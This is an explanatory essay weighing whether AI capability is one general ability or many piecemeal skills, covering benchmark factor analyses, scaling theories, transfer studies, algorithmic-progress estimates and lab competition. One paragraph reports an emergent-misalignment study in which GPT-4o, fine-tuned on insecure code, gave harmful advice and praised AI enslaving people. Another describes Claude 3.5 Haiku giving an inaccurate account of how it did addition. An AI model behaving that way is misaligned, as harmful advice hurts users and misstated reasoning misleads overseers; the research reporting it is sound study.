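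But transformers did much better than the earlier recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, the older networks made poor use of words from much earlier in a passage. Yet in 2015 a recurrent network was a reasonable design for language. So the claim fails for the comparison that matters most to this debate, between the best design people have and one they haven't found yet. Researchers have also tried to measure how much the switch to transformers helped, compared with other ideas and with more computing.

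The second claim has held up better. Every broad AI system needs an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, and nobody has found a small set of principles that replaces it. But Hanson was wrong about, or at least didn't expect, how much of that detail one simple process could learn from text people had already written. His argument for steady progress depends on people paying for the detail piece by piece. They still do this for training environments, selected data and the surrounding software, but much less for the rest. The argument would have very little support left if a developer stopped buying training environments and its next model was just as good at the jobs those environments covered.

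## Is a language model's ability one thing or many skills?

The number of training environments a developer has to buy depends on whether a model that gets better at one job also gets better at others. Researchers can look for shared ability with a method psychologists use on people. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then check whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

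Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests in 2024. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, more than the 40 to 60 per cent usual in people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests seemed to measure knowledge the models had picked up in training.

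Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. They found a single factor, whose loadings ranged from 0.77 for extremely hard exam questions to 0.94 for graduate-level science. The average of the ten squared loadings shows that this factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in scores.

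Three other studies used different samples and methods. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gathered scores mostly from developers' own reports. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download.

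| Study | Models | Tests | Share that one factor or component accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Zhu and Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of test scores that explains as much of the variance as possible. Factor analysis first separates out the variance specific to each test, and Kearns's figure excludes that variance.

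The samples are also less independent than they appear. Two of the five studies drew on the same leaderboard. Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings, and the open models on Kearns's leaderboard use only 64 distinct architectures. Still, everyone who has looked for a common factor has found a large one.

### What fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"?

In Krakauer's paper, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 per cent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among seven released over the following six months. The five benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The models' general scores kept rising, although the paper's title suggests that they became less capable.

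Krakauer thinks the share fell because developers stopped following the same approach and began to specialise. That may be right, but the later models also averaged 80 per cent on the benchmarks, up from 59. When most models score near the top of a benchmark, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations drop even if nobody specialises. With only seven models, chance can also easily move a correlation from 0.9 to 0.7. A separate test found a change in early 2024, though Krakauer warns that it reuses nearly all the same models at every step.

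He also reports a share of 64 per cent for models released after September 2024, based on four models and four benchmarks, which he says is too few to test. With only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a share of roughly 60 per cent on average, so the figure is almost uninformative.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the correlations he cites would be negative on average even without such trade-offs. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general component, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark means lower scores on the others. If the remaining scores were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate at −0.25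 on average, almost exactly what he found.

Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding, at 0.53. This could mean hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities, although no second component passed his test for statistical significance.

Coding and hard general knowledge correlated at only 0.04 in his data, but this is weak evidence against a single general ability. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, and with so few models, a true correlation of 0.6 could look like zero. The best models were also scoring around 90 per cent on the coding benchmark by the time the knowledge benchmark came out in 2024, so their coding scores had little room to differ.

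Krakauer writes that six benchmarks have 28 correlations between them, all positive, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. The 28 belongs to a different set of eight benchmarks that he describes in the next sentence. All the correlations are positive in both sets, so the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion.

### Size, age and shared text

As with Shalizi's cars, the main factor could simply be size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49.

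The amount of computing used in training could have the same effect, and so could the training text. Text from the web mixes many subjects, so a model trained on more of it learns more French, chemistry and programming, even if learning French doesn't help it with chemistry.

Kearns tried to separate size from ability. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes counting objects, spotting sarcasm and tracking items that people swap. Models' scores on any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounted for about a quarter of the original correlation.

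Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities determine its scores along S-shaped curves. He found three main factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, instead of one with 72 per cent. They roughly correspond to simple listing and parsing, a feel for meaning, and tracking a situation over many steps. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

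His own comparisons don't support that conclusion very well. When he used the S-shaped curves but left size out, the factors came to 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before. So the split came from treating scores as S-shaped, not from controlling for size. He also tested how well each approach predicted scores on a task left out of the fitting. His approach had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for one based on principal components, a difference far from statistically significant. Size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, a language model's scores on other tasks shouldn't predict a new score so much better than its size does.

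Developers rarely publish the sizes of their most advanced models, so outsiders cannot repeat this analysis for them. Zhu used release date instead, which explained about half the variation in models' scores on the leading factor. After he adjusted every benchmark for release date, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

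Size and date are a large part of predicting progress, though someone who wants to know what a model is good at should try to remove their effects. If larger models with more training do better at nearly everything, a developer can improve thousands of skills without finding a separate idea for each. A general learner would look like this from the outside. But the finished model could still have many parts, because overlapping parts can also produce one factor, as Thomson's dice did.

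### Two tests that disagree

Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents, operating a computer from the command line and handling a bank's customers. He tested whether these measure something that exam-style benchmarks don't. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the scores, and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

In his structural test, he adjusted for release date and checked whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. They did not, and only one factor was large enough to keep.

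In his predictive test, he hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict it from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77.1 per cent of the variation in the work benchmarks, and three separate factors explained 80.8 per cent. The improvement is small but probably not luck, so one score isn't enough on this test.

Both results can be right because the tests have different thresholds. With 96 entries, a second component needs an eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance it captures) of about 1.57 to stand out from chance, and Zhu's second component had an eigenvalue of 0.91. A pattern too weak to count as a factor can still improve a prediction slightly.

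The predictive result doesn't show that practical work needs a special ability. Using three factors helped at least as much with the eight other benchmarks as with the four work benchmarks. When Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors and may have helped to predict it. The advantage also appeared with the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

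Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over the whole range of tasks it might face, and argue that we can measure this without assuming that a hidden factor called intelligence produces it. They are right that breadth can have many causes. But someone still has to choose and weight the tasks, and an average over known tasks only helps predict performance on a new task if the new task has something in common with them.

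The paper also offers a second measure of generality, which falls as a model's successes spread over a wider range of difficulty. By this formula, a model that solves every problem up to difficulty 2 is less general than one that solves every problem up to difficulty 1, which can't be the intended result.

### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

Language models' prediction errors fall smoothly as the models grow. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT showed that a large number of separate skills could produce this smooth curve, which many people take as a sign that one underlying ability is improving. They called their theory the quantization model of neural scaling.

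According to the theory, predicting text takes many discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. One might be continuing a numbered list, and another closing a bracket. Some are needed far more often than others. If we rank them by how often they are needed, the *k*-th skill has a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*a*+1), where *a* sets how quickly skills become rare. The network learns the most useful skills first.

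After it has learned *n* skills, its remaining avoidable errors come from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

Σ *k*^−(*a*+1) for all *k* > *n*, which is approximately *n*^−*a* / *a*

The avoidable loss, meaning the part of the prediction error that more skills could remove, is therefore proportional to *n*^−*a*. At *a* = 0.5, quadrupling the number of skills halves this loss, because 4^−0.5 is one half. A network with 100 skills has 7.6 per cent of its initial avoidable loss left, one with 400 has 3.8 per cent, and one with 1,600 has 1.9 per cent.

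Some of these skills matter far more often than others. At *a* = 0.5, the most common skill matters in 38 per cent of predictions, and the hundredth most common in about 0.04 per cent. In the earlier case, a few huge tools made progress lumpy, but here the network learns the most common skills almost at once. Each later skill adds little, so overall performance improves smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

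If every skill takes up the same amount of space in the network, four times as many skills need four times as many parameters, but more than four times as much text. Skill 400 is eight times as rare as skill 100, so it takes eight times as much text to include it equally often. At the exponent of about 0.08 that Michaud and colleagues measured in a family of real language models, halving the avoidable loss takes several thousand times as many skills and, on this assumption, several thousand times as many parameters and even more text.

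The theory fits Hanson's picture of a mind with a great many parts of unequal value, except that people don't have to invent each part. The same training process that produced the first 399 skills will produce the 400th if the developer provides enough computing power and text.

### Testing the theory

Michaud and colleagues first tried the theory on an artificial problem made up of hundreds of small puzzles, some much more common than others. The network learned to solve each puzzle fairly suddenly, and its average error fell smoothly, as predicted. In 2024 Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues worked out a simple mathematical version of this problem and used it to predict when a real network would acquire each skill. Both results show that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the problem.

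The theory is harder to test on real text, because nobody has a list of the skills involved. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small language model's predictions by how each would change the network during training, assuming that predictions using the same skill would change it in similar ways. Some groups matched recognizable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or starting a new line when the current one reached its usual length. Group sizes roughly followed a power law, though a steeper one than the theory implied. Some predictions improved abruptly as models grew, but others improved gradually, perhaps because they depended on several skills.

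A 2025 study by Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark suggests that skills aren't always independent. They built artificial puzzles in which harder skills combined easier ones. A network sometimes learned a hard skill much faster when it was trained on the whole range of skills than on that skill alone. They also found that skills didn't always occupy separate parts of a network, so removing one could damage others. If this is true of real models, the most efficient way to make a narrow tool may be to train a broad one first, which is roughly what companies do when they adapt a foundation model.

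The smooth curve can also be explained without discrete skills. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in 2025 that networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. A wider network has more room for them, and the interference is inversely proportional to its width. This gives a smooth power law for many distributions of concepts, and the open language models they examined fitted it well. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with many separate skills but isn't evidence for them.

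### Good at one version, bad at the next

Language models often do better on one version of a problem than on another, which we wouldn't expect if they had one general ability. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. The model got 51 per cent right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the steps are the same. OpenAI's later o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, scored much higher but still did better on likely sentences.

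In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on a set of such problems fell by as much as 65 per cent.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a larger gap between text and pictures. They gave ten models from 2025 a puzzle common in intelligence tests, a grid of nine patterns with the last one missing. The patterns were either shapes or strings of characters, and each puzzle had eight possible answers. GPT-5 got 54 per cent of the text puzzles right and 28 per cent of the picture puzzles. People did better on the pictures, with about 81 per cent right compared with 43 per cent on the text, but only nine people took the text version and the picture score comes from an earlier study.

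In another test, models had to find hidden tokens by opening boxes without searching the same empty box again. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the hard version when it saw only pictures, and 0.99 when it also got a written description that added no information about the boxes. People mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked, while the models had trouble using the full history they were given.

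These results come from the same paper that found that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance. The two findings are compatible because factor analysis only measures differences between models, just as it does with people. If every model were excellent at chemistry and hopeless at reading clocks, the correlations between test scores could still be perfect. We therefore can't infer from a strong general factor whether a model has the balanced abilities of a competent adult.

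The picture puzzles suggest at least one partly separate skill. Ten models' scores on them had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average scores on standard benchmarks, and the best model, the open Qwen3-VL, scored 49 per cent. Ten models are too few to be sure. Newer models may also have closed particular gaps, but the same rise in score could come from better general ability or from training on that kind of problem.

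### What researchers find inside

Researchers can also look inside a model to trace how it reaches an answer. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic in 2024, using several open models. They found a collection of simple rules in individual neurons, rather than the column method that children learn at school. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers is even. No rule is enough alone, but together they usually make the right answer the model's most likely output.

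Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the answer's size and, separately, computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. It combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

These seem to be narrow tools, but the model used them for more than one task. The part that handles adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from its number, which requires the same addition. Some of the parts that represent "small" and "opposite" were shared between English, French and Chinese, and the shared proportion was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. Hanson's version of the tools view describes this kind of reuse. The increase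 with size suggests that training can also make a model's tools more general.

Training sometimes produces a compact method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a tiny network that had learned to add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock face. The network first memorised the examples, then developed a single procedure, based on rotations around a circle, that worked for all of them. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some larger language models also use rotations for ordinary addition, so heuristics may be only part of how these models add.

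A good test is whether a network discovers a simple principle when one exists. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then trained it a little further to estimate the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had found Newton's law of gravity. Instead, its estimates implied a strange formula that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. It had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough for predicting orbits. This shows that accurate prediction didn't require the law, but not that no network could find it. People also predicted the planets well for centuries before Newton found the law.

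### Adding skills a few at a time

In *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, says that progress got harder once developers had used nearly all the open information on the web. To make a model competent in a niche of medicine or finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of text on that niche, clean it and paraphrase it. Ng points out that people can adapt to a wider range of tasks with far less reading and practice. He still expects this piecemeal work to bring rapid progress.

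Dwarkesh Patel is more sceptical in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that another laboratory would prepare its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks, which change from day to day. He argues that she is valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

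Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current methods to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which companies paid specialists to help write their knowledge into programs as rules. Companies now pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers for a model to imitate, and Millidge takes this as a sign that models still lack the "critical core of learning".

The comparison with expert systems is only partly fair. Those systems could do almost nothing outside their rules, while a language model already knows a great deal before any specialist writes a question for it. A reader of Patel's post suggested that practice in enough different environments might produce a general ability to handle new situations, just as reading enough different text produced general knowledge. The reader also noted that copies of a model can pool what they learn. If a model needs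 1,000 times as much practice as a person, 10,000 copies practising at once could together learn a job ten times as fast as a person. This would make piecemeal training much faster, but only for jobs that thousands of copies can practise.

### Does training in one field help in others?

Researchers can test whether practice at one skill improves others more easily in models than in people, because they can train copies of one model on different material and compare them. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained models with and without computer code in their early training text. Code made the models up to 8 per cent better at reasoning in ordinary language, about 4 per cent better on general knowledge questions, and 12 times as good at writing code. Practice with code therefore improved other skills, but it improved coding far more.

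Training a language model further on one skill can improve or harm its other skills, depending partly on the training method. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason, mainly on mathematics. Most had improved a lot at mathematics and hardly at all elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers made it better at them.

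How much a model gains from training in another field also depends on the subject being tested. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train models in six fields and tested each model in all of them. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when they had trained in a different field. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulating what a program does and working with tables unless they practised those tasks directly. Mathematics, coding and science are also the fields that appear most often in ordinary training text.

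This makes sense if practice with rewards mostly teaches a model to use skills it already has. In another 2025 experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model's answers at random. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve many of those problems. Random rewards didn't have this effect on most models from other developers.

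Training a model on one narrow task can occasionally change its behavior on many unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. In about a fifth of its answers to a set of unrelated questions, the resulting model did things like give harmful advice or praise the idea of AI enslaving people. A model trained on examples in which the user clearly wanted insecure code for a class did not do this. The result shows that some part of the model affects its answers on almost every subject, and that a little training in one field can change that part. But the training spread a tendency to behave badly rather than an ability, so the result doesn't show that skills transfer equally well.

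Training on one task seems to improve models at other tasks more than it did people in the brain-training experiments, but much less than it would if every task used one faculty. Hanson's expensive parts are probably the ones that ordinary text barely covers. Training a model to solve algebra problems may also make it better at coding, but a model that has to read one laboratory's slides may need practice on those slides.

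## Has AI progress come in large steps, and has one project pulled away?

Hanson expects AI to advance as most fields do, mainly through small gains. To test that, we need to know how uneven progress usually is. He prefers to measure this with citations, since researchers tend to cite important work more often.

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared articles from 14 fields. An article with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the 14 distributions nearly matched, and a single lognormal curve fitted them all well. On that curve, the top tenth of cited articles get about 44 per cent of the citations and the top hundredth about 12 per cent. The top tenth of innovations took a larger share of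 the returns than that in every sample Scherer and Harhoff compared. Cybernetics was the closest of the 14 fields to AI. Its most cited article from 1999 had 100 citations, less than 2 per cent of the total for 704 articles.

Citations are fairly similar in their lumpiness across most fields. Hanson went a little too far when he told AI Impacts in 2019 that they are equally lumpy in every field, even mathematics, where people like to think that a few elegant results matter most. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) compared 184 fields, including articles that nobody had cited. They measured the share of each field's articles that had more than 2.36 times the field's average number of citations. A tenth of all articles passed this threshold, but the share ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in research on paper and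 wood. It fell below 9 or above 11 per cent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Much of the difference came from uncited articles.

In 2018 Hanson said that citations could change his mind about AI. If machine learning was making unusually large discoveries, its recent citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they weren't. Nobody seems to have published the comparison, which would be difficult. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when citations are counted over three years instead of ten, so recent papers make a poor sample. Machine learning has also grown very quickly, and many new papers citing the same few older ones could concentrate citations even if no discovery was unusually large.

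Hanson himself raised another problem, which is that citations might reflect an advance's rank in its field instead of its size. Suppose the best idea in one field is worth ten times as much as the second best, while in another field it is worth only 10 per cent more. If researchers in both fields cite the best idea most and the second best somewhat less, the two citation curves can look the same. Hanson thought this unlikely, but said he would want clear evidence that some fields have lumpier advances than others.

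### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 has been rising by two units a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five and is 95 years early. A jump of at least ten years counts as substantial, and one of at least 100 years as large. A jump is also called robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

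Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from the ten events that Grace counted. The 14 jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in an average trend. AI Impacts had picked trends it suspected of containing jumps, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

Thirty-two of the 39 large jumps were in single features of a product, such as a ship's size. None was in the six trends that best approximated how well a product did its job. Grace gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. The ship never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. It was about 400 years early if we expect ships to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a steeper curve that also fits the earlier data.

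Some jumps come from steady progress that suddenly becomes useful for something new. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year, but they couldn't hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one crossed nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

AI Impacts found no substantial jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no substantial jump in image recognition from AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 contest and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. However, it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison.

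This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI can advance so much in ten years. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an idea worth ten years of progress would cut it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An idea that cut it by a factor of 1,000 could put one laboratory far ahead of the others without counting as a substantial jump.

Software has usually improved fairly smoothly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps. A reader of Overcoming Bias gave a more detailed example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program of 2015 gained about 400 rating points in a year.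 Two changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest.

### What single ideas have been worth

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training a language model to a given standard took about 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. The table gives their results, along with three larger changes they assessed in other ways.

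| Change | Computing needed before, divided by computing needed after |
|---|---|
| New schedule for how fast the network learns | Less than 1.05 |
| New activation function, the rule by which each artificial neuron responds | 1.17 |
| New way of recording word order | 1.44 |
| New method of adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rescaling signals before each block of calculations instead of after it | 1.87 |
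| Using only part of the network for each word | Up to 2, from other studies |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7, calculated for 2023 |
| Replacing recurrent networks with transformers | 352, extrapolated to 2023 |

The smaller gains also overlap. If they multiplied, all the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, would have made the small model 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine. Swapping one part at a time would therefore give each part too much credit.

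To explain the gap between a gain of 7.9 and one of 22,000, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. As the computing *C* increased, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.089 for an early-style transformer and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with computing *C*, an LSTM needs computing proportional to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or *C*^1.33. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing.

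An idea can become more valuable with scale because it removes a limit that barely affects small models. A small model has learned too little to make much use of a word from three pages back. A large model can use that word, so a design that loses information about distant words wastes more of the model's ability.

The balance between model size and the amount of training text also matters more for larger models. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra computing on bigger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase the amount of text as fast as model size. The two recipes give similar results for fairly small models, but the difference grows as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the first recipe and then the second, but they can't confirm this for many models.

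Together, the changes account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the credit is divided using logarithms. The switch to transformers gets 72 per cent of the credit, and the switch and the better balance together get 88 per cent.

Hanson asked whether the best architecture adds 10 per cent to performance or multiplies it by 100. Most changes to the transformer added between 5 and 90 per cent, which is closer to the 10 per cent he expected. The transformer itself multiplied efficiency by less than eight in the smallest comparison and, if the extrapolation is right, by several hundred for the largest models of 2023. Even the gain at small scale is far more than 10 per cent, so he was wrong about the most important case.

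The 352 figure is very uncertain, however. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that the experiments stopped at a scale at least 100,000 times smaller than that of the largest models. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total about twice as high. The transformer and the better balance still account for most of the measured progress in each of these cases.

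These measurements provide some of the evidence Hanson wanted on citations. The papers that introduced transformers and Adam, a method of adjusting a network's parameters, each have well over 100,000 citations. Yet a version of Adam reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 1.67 in these experiments. Adam may deserve its citations, because people use it for nearly every kind of network, but anyone who judged the two ideas by citations would think they were steps of about the same size.

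### The part that data plays

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training text, but Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models on different combinations of each year's public methods and public text, from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tested, better text was worth a factor of 12 and better methods a factor of 3.7.

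That need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, when everyone was already using transformers. Both studies find that changes to model design since then have been fairly modest. Much of the work on training text also fits Hanson's description of innovation. The first collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Later ones covered far more of the web, and their makers kept finding better ways to extract the text, remove duplicates and filter out bad pages.

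Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, which have room for mediocre text and are harmed more by a shortage of it. They add that much research on model design has aimed to make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit their method measures only a little.

Beren Millidge had argued earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. But he thought that new algorithms had recently begun to matter more, including methods for training by reward and larger changes to architecture. Epoch AI finds his argument persuasive but isn't sure that it holds quantitatively. Epoch AI also notes that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, so at least some of the detail is expensive, as Hanson would expect.

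The overall rate of progress is no better established than its causes. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls tenfold a year, but it thinks the factor could easily be anywhere from 2 to 50. Three published estimates agree on a halving time of six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because two of the estimates are for training a model and the third is for running one.

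### How one idea can look like steady progress

If researchers had found no new ideas after the transformer, methods would still have seemed to improve by about 60 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, though not when measured against an earlier transformer. This is because the computing behind leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it (4.1^0.33 is about 1.6).

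A smooth trend is weak evidence that progress comes from many small ideas, because one big idea can also produce a smooth trend. Its benefits can arrive gradually over many years while developers wait for enough money and chips, and for the small matching insights Hanson describes.

This pattern also makes it harder for a small team to find the next big idea in secret. A researcher with little computing power might see only a modest improvement from an idea that would yield a gain of hundreds of times at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable ideas might even make small models worse. In that case, only a laboratory that could afford a large experiment would discover the idea's value.

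Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The change came at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster pace had continued but not increased.

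Single models have stayed close to this trend. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. A rise of 14 points a year from there would give 151.6 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out and scored 150, and 166.7 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out and scored 167. GPT-5 was about six weeks behind the trend, and Astra was almost exactly on it.

The acceleration of 2024 looks more like a change of speed than a jump. Grace found the same pattern in several of her cases. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before researchers discovered a new family of them in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. But an index that averages many benchmarks is smoother than the separate tests, so a sudden gain in one field may not show up in it, even if that field matters most.

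### Has any developer pulled away?

A large discovery gives one project a lead only if others can't use it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could build one. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer was by far the most valuable idea in the field, but Google didn't stay in first place. OpenAI had its first transformer language model within a year, and by 2020 it had the best-known one.

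GPT-4 probably held the longest clear lead since then. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, it stayed ahead of other companies' models from the spring of 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. First place then moved among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and, for a while, xAI, often within a few months. In early September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model had scored 58.

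Models that anyone can download have usually been further behind. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about a year. A year later it estimated an average gap of about three months on its Capabilities Index. In September 2026 Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, still a substantial 12 points below the leading model, from Anthropic.

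Followers can catch up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Followers can move fast partly because they can learn from the leader's products. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability and took about 3 per cent as much computing to train. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

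Public rankings can miss a company's lead if its best model is unreleased. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety test results. A laboratory's best model may therefore be some way ahead of the best one customers can use.

In 2016 Hanson predicted on Overcoming Bias that the first human-level AI would come from a great many teams, probably in many firms, with none very far ahead of the others. So far he has been right that no team is very far ahead. He seems less right about the number of teams, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the strongest models. Even these companies don't work alone, since they depend on others for chips, data and published research.

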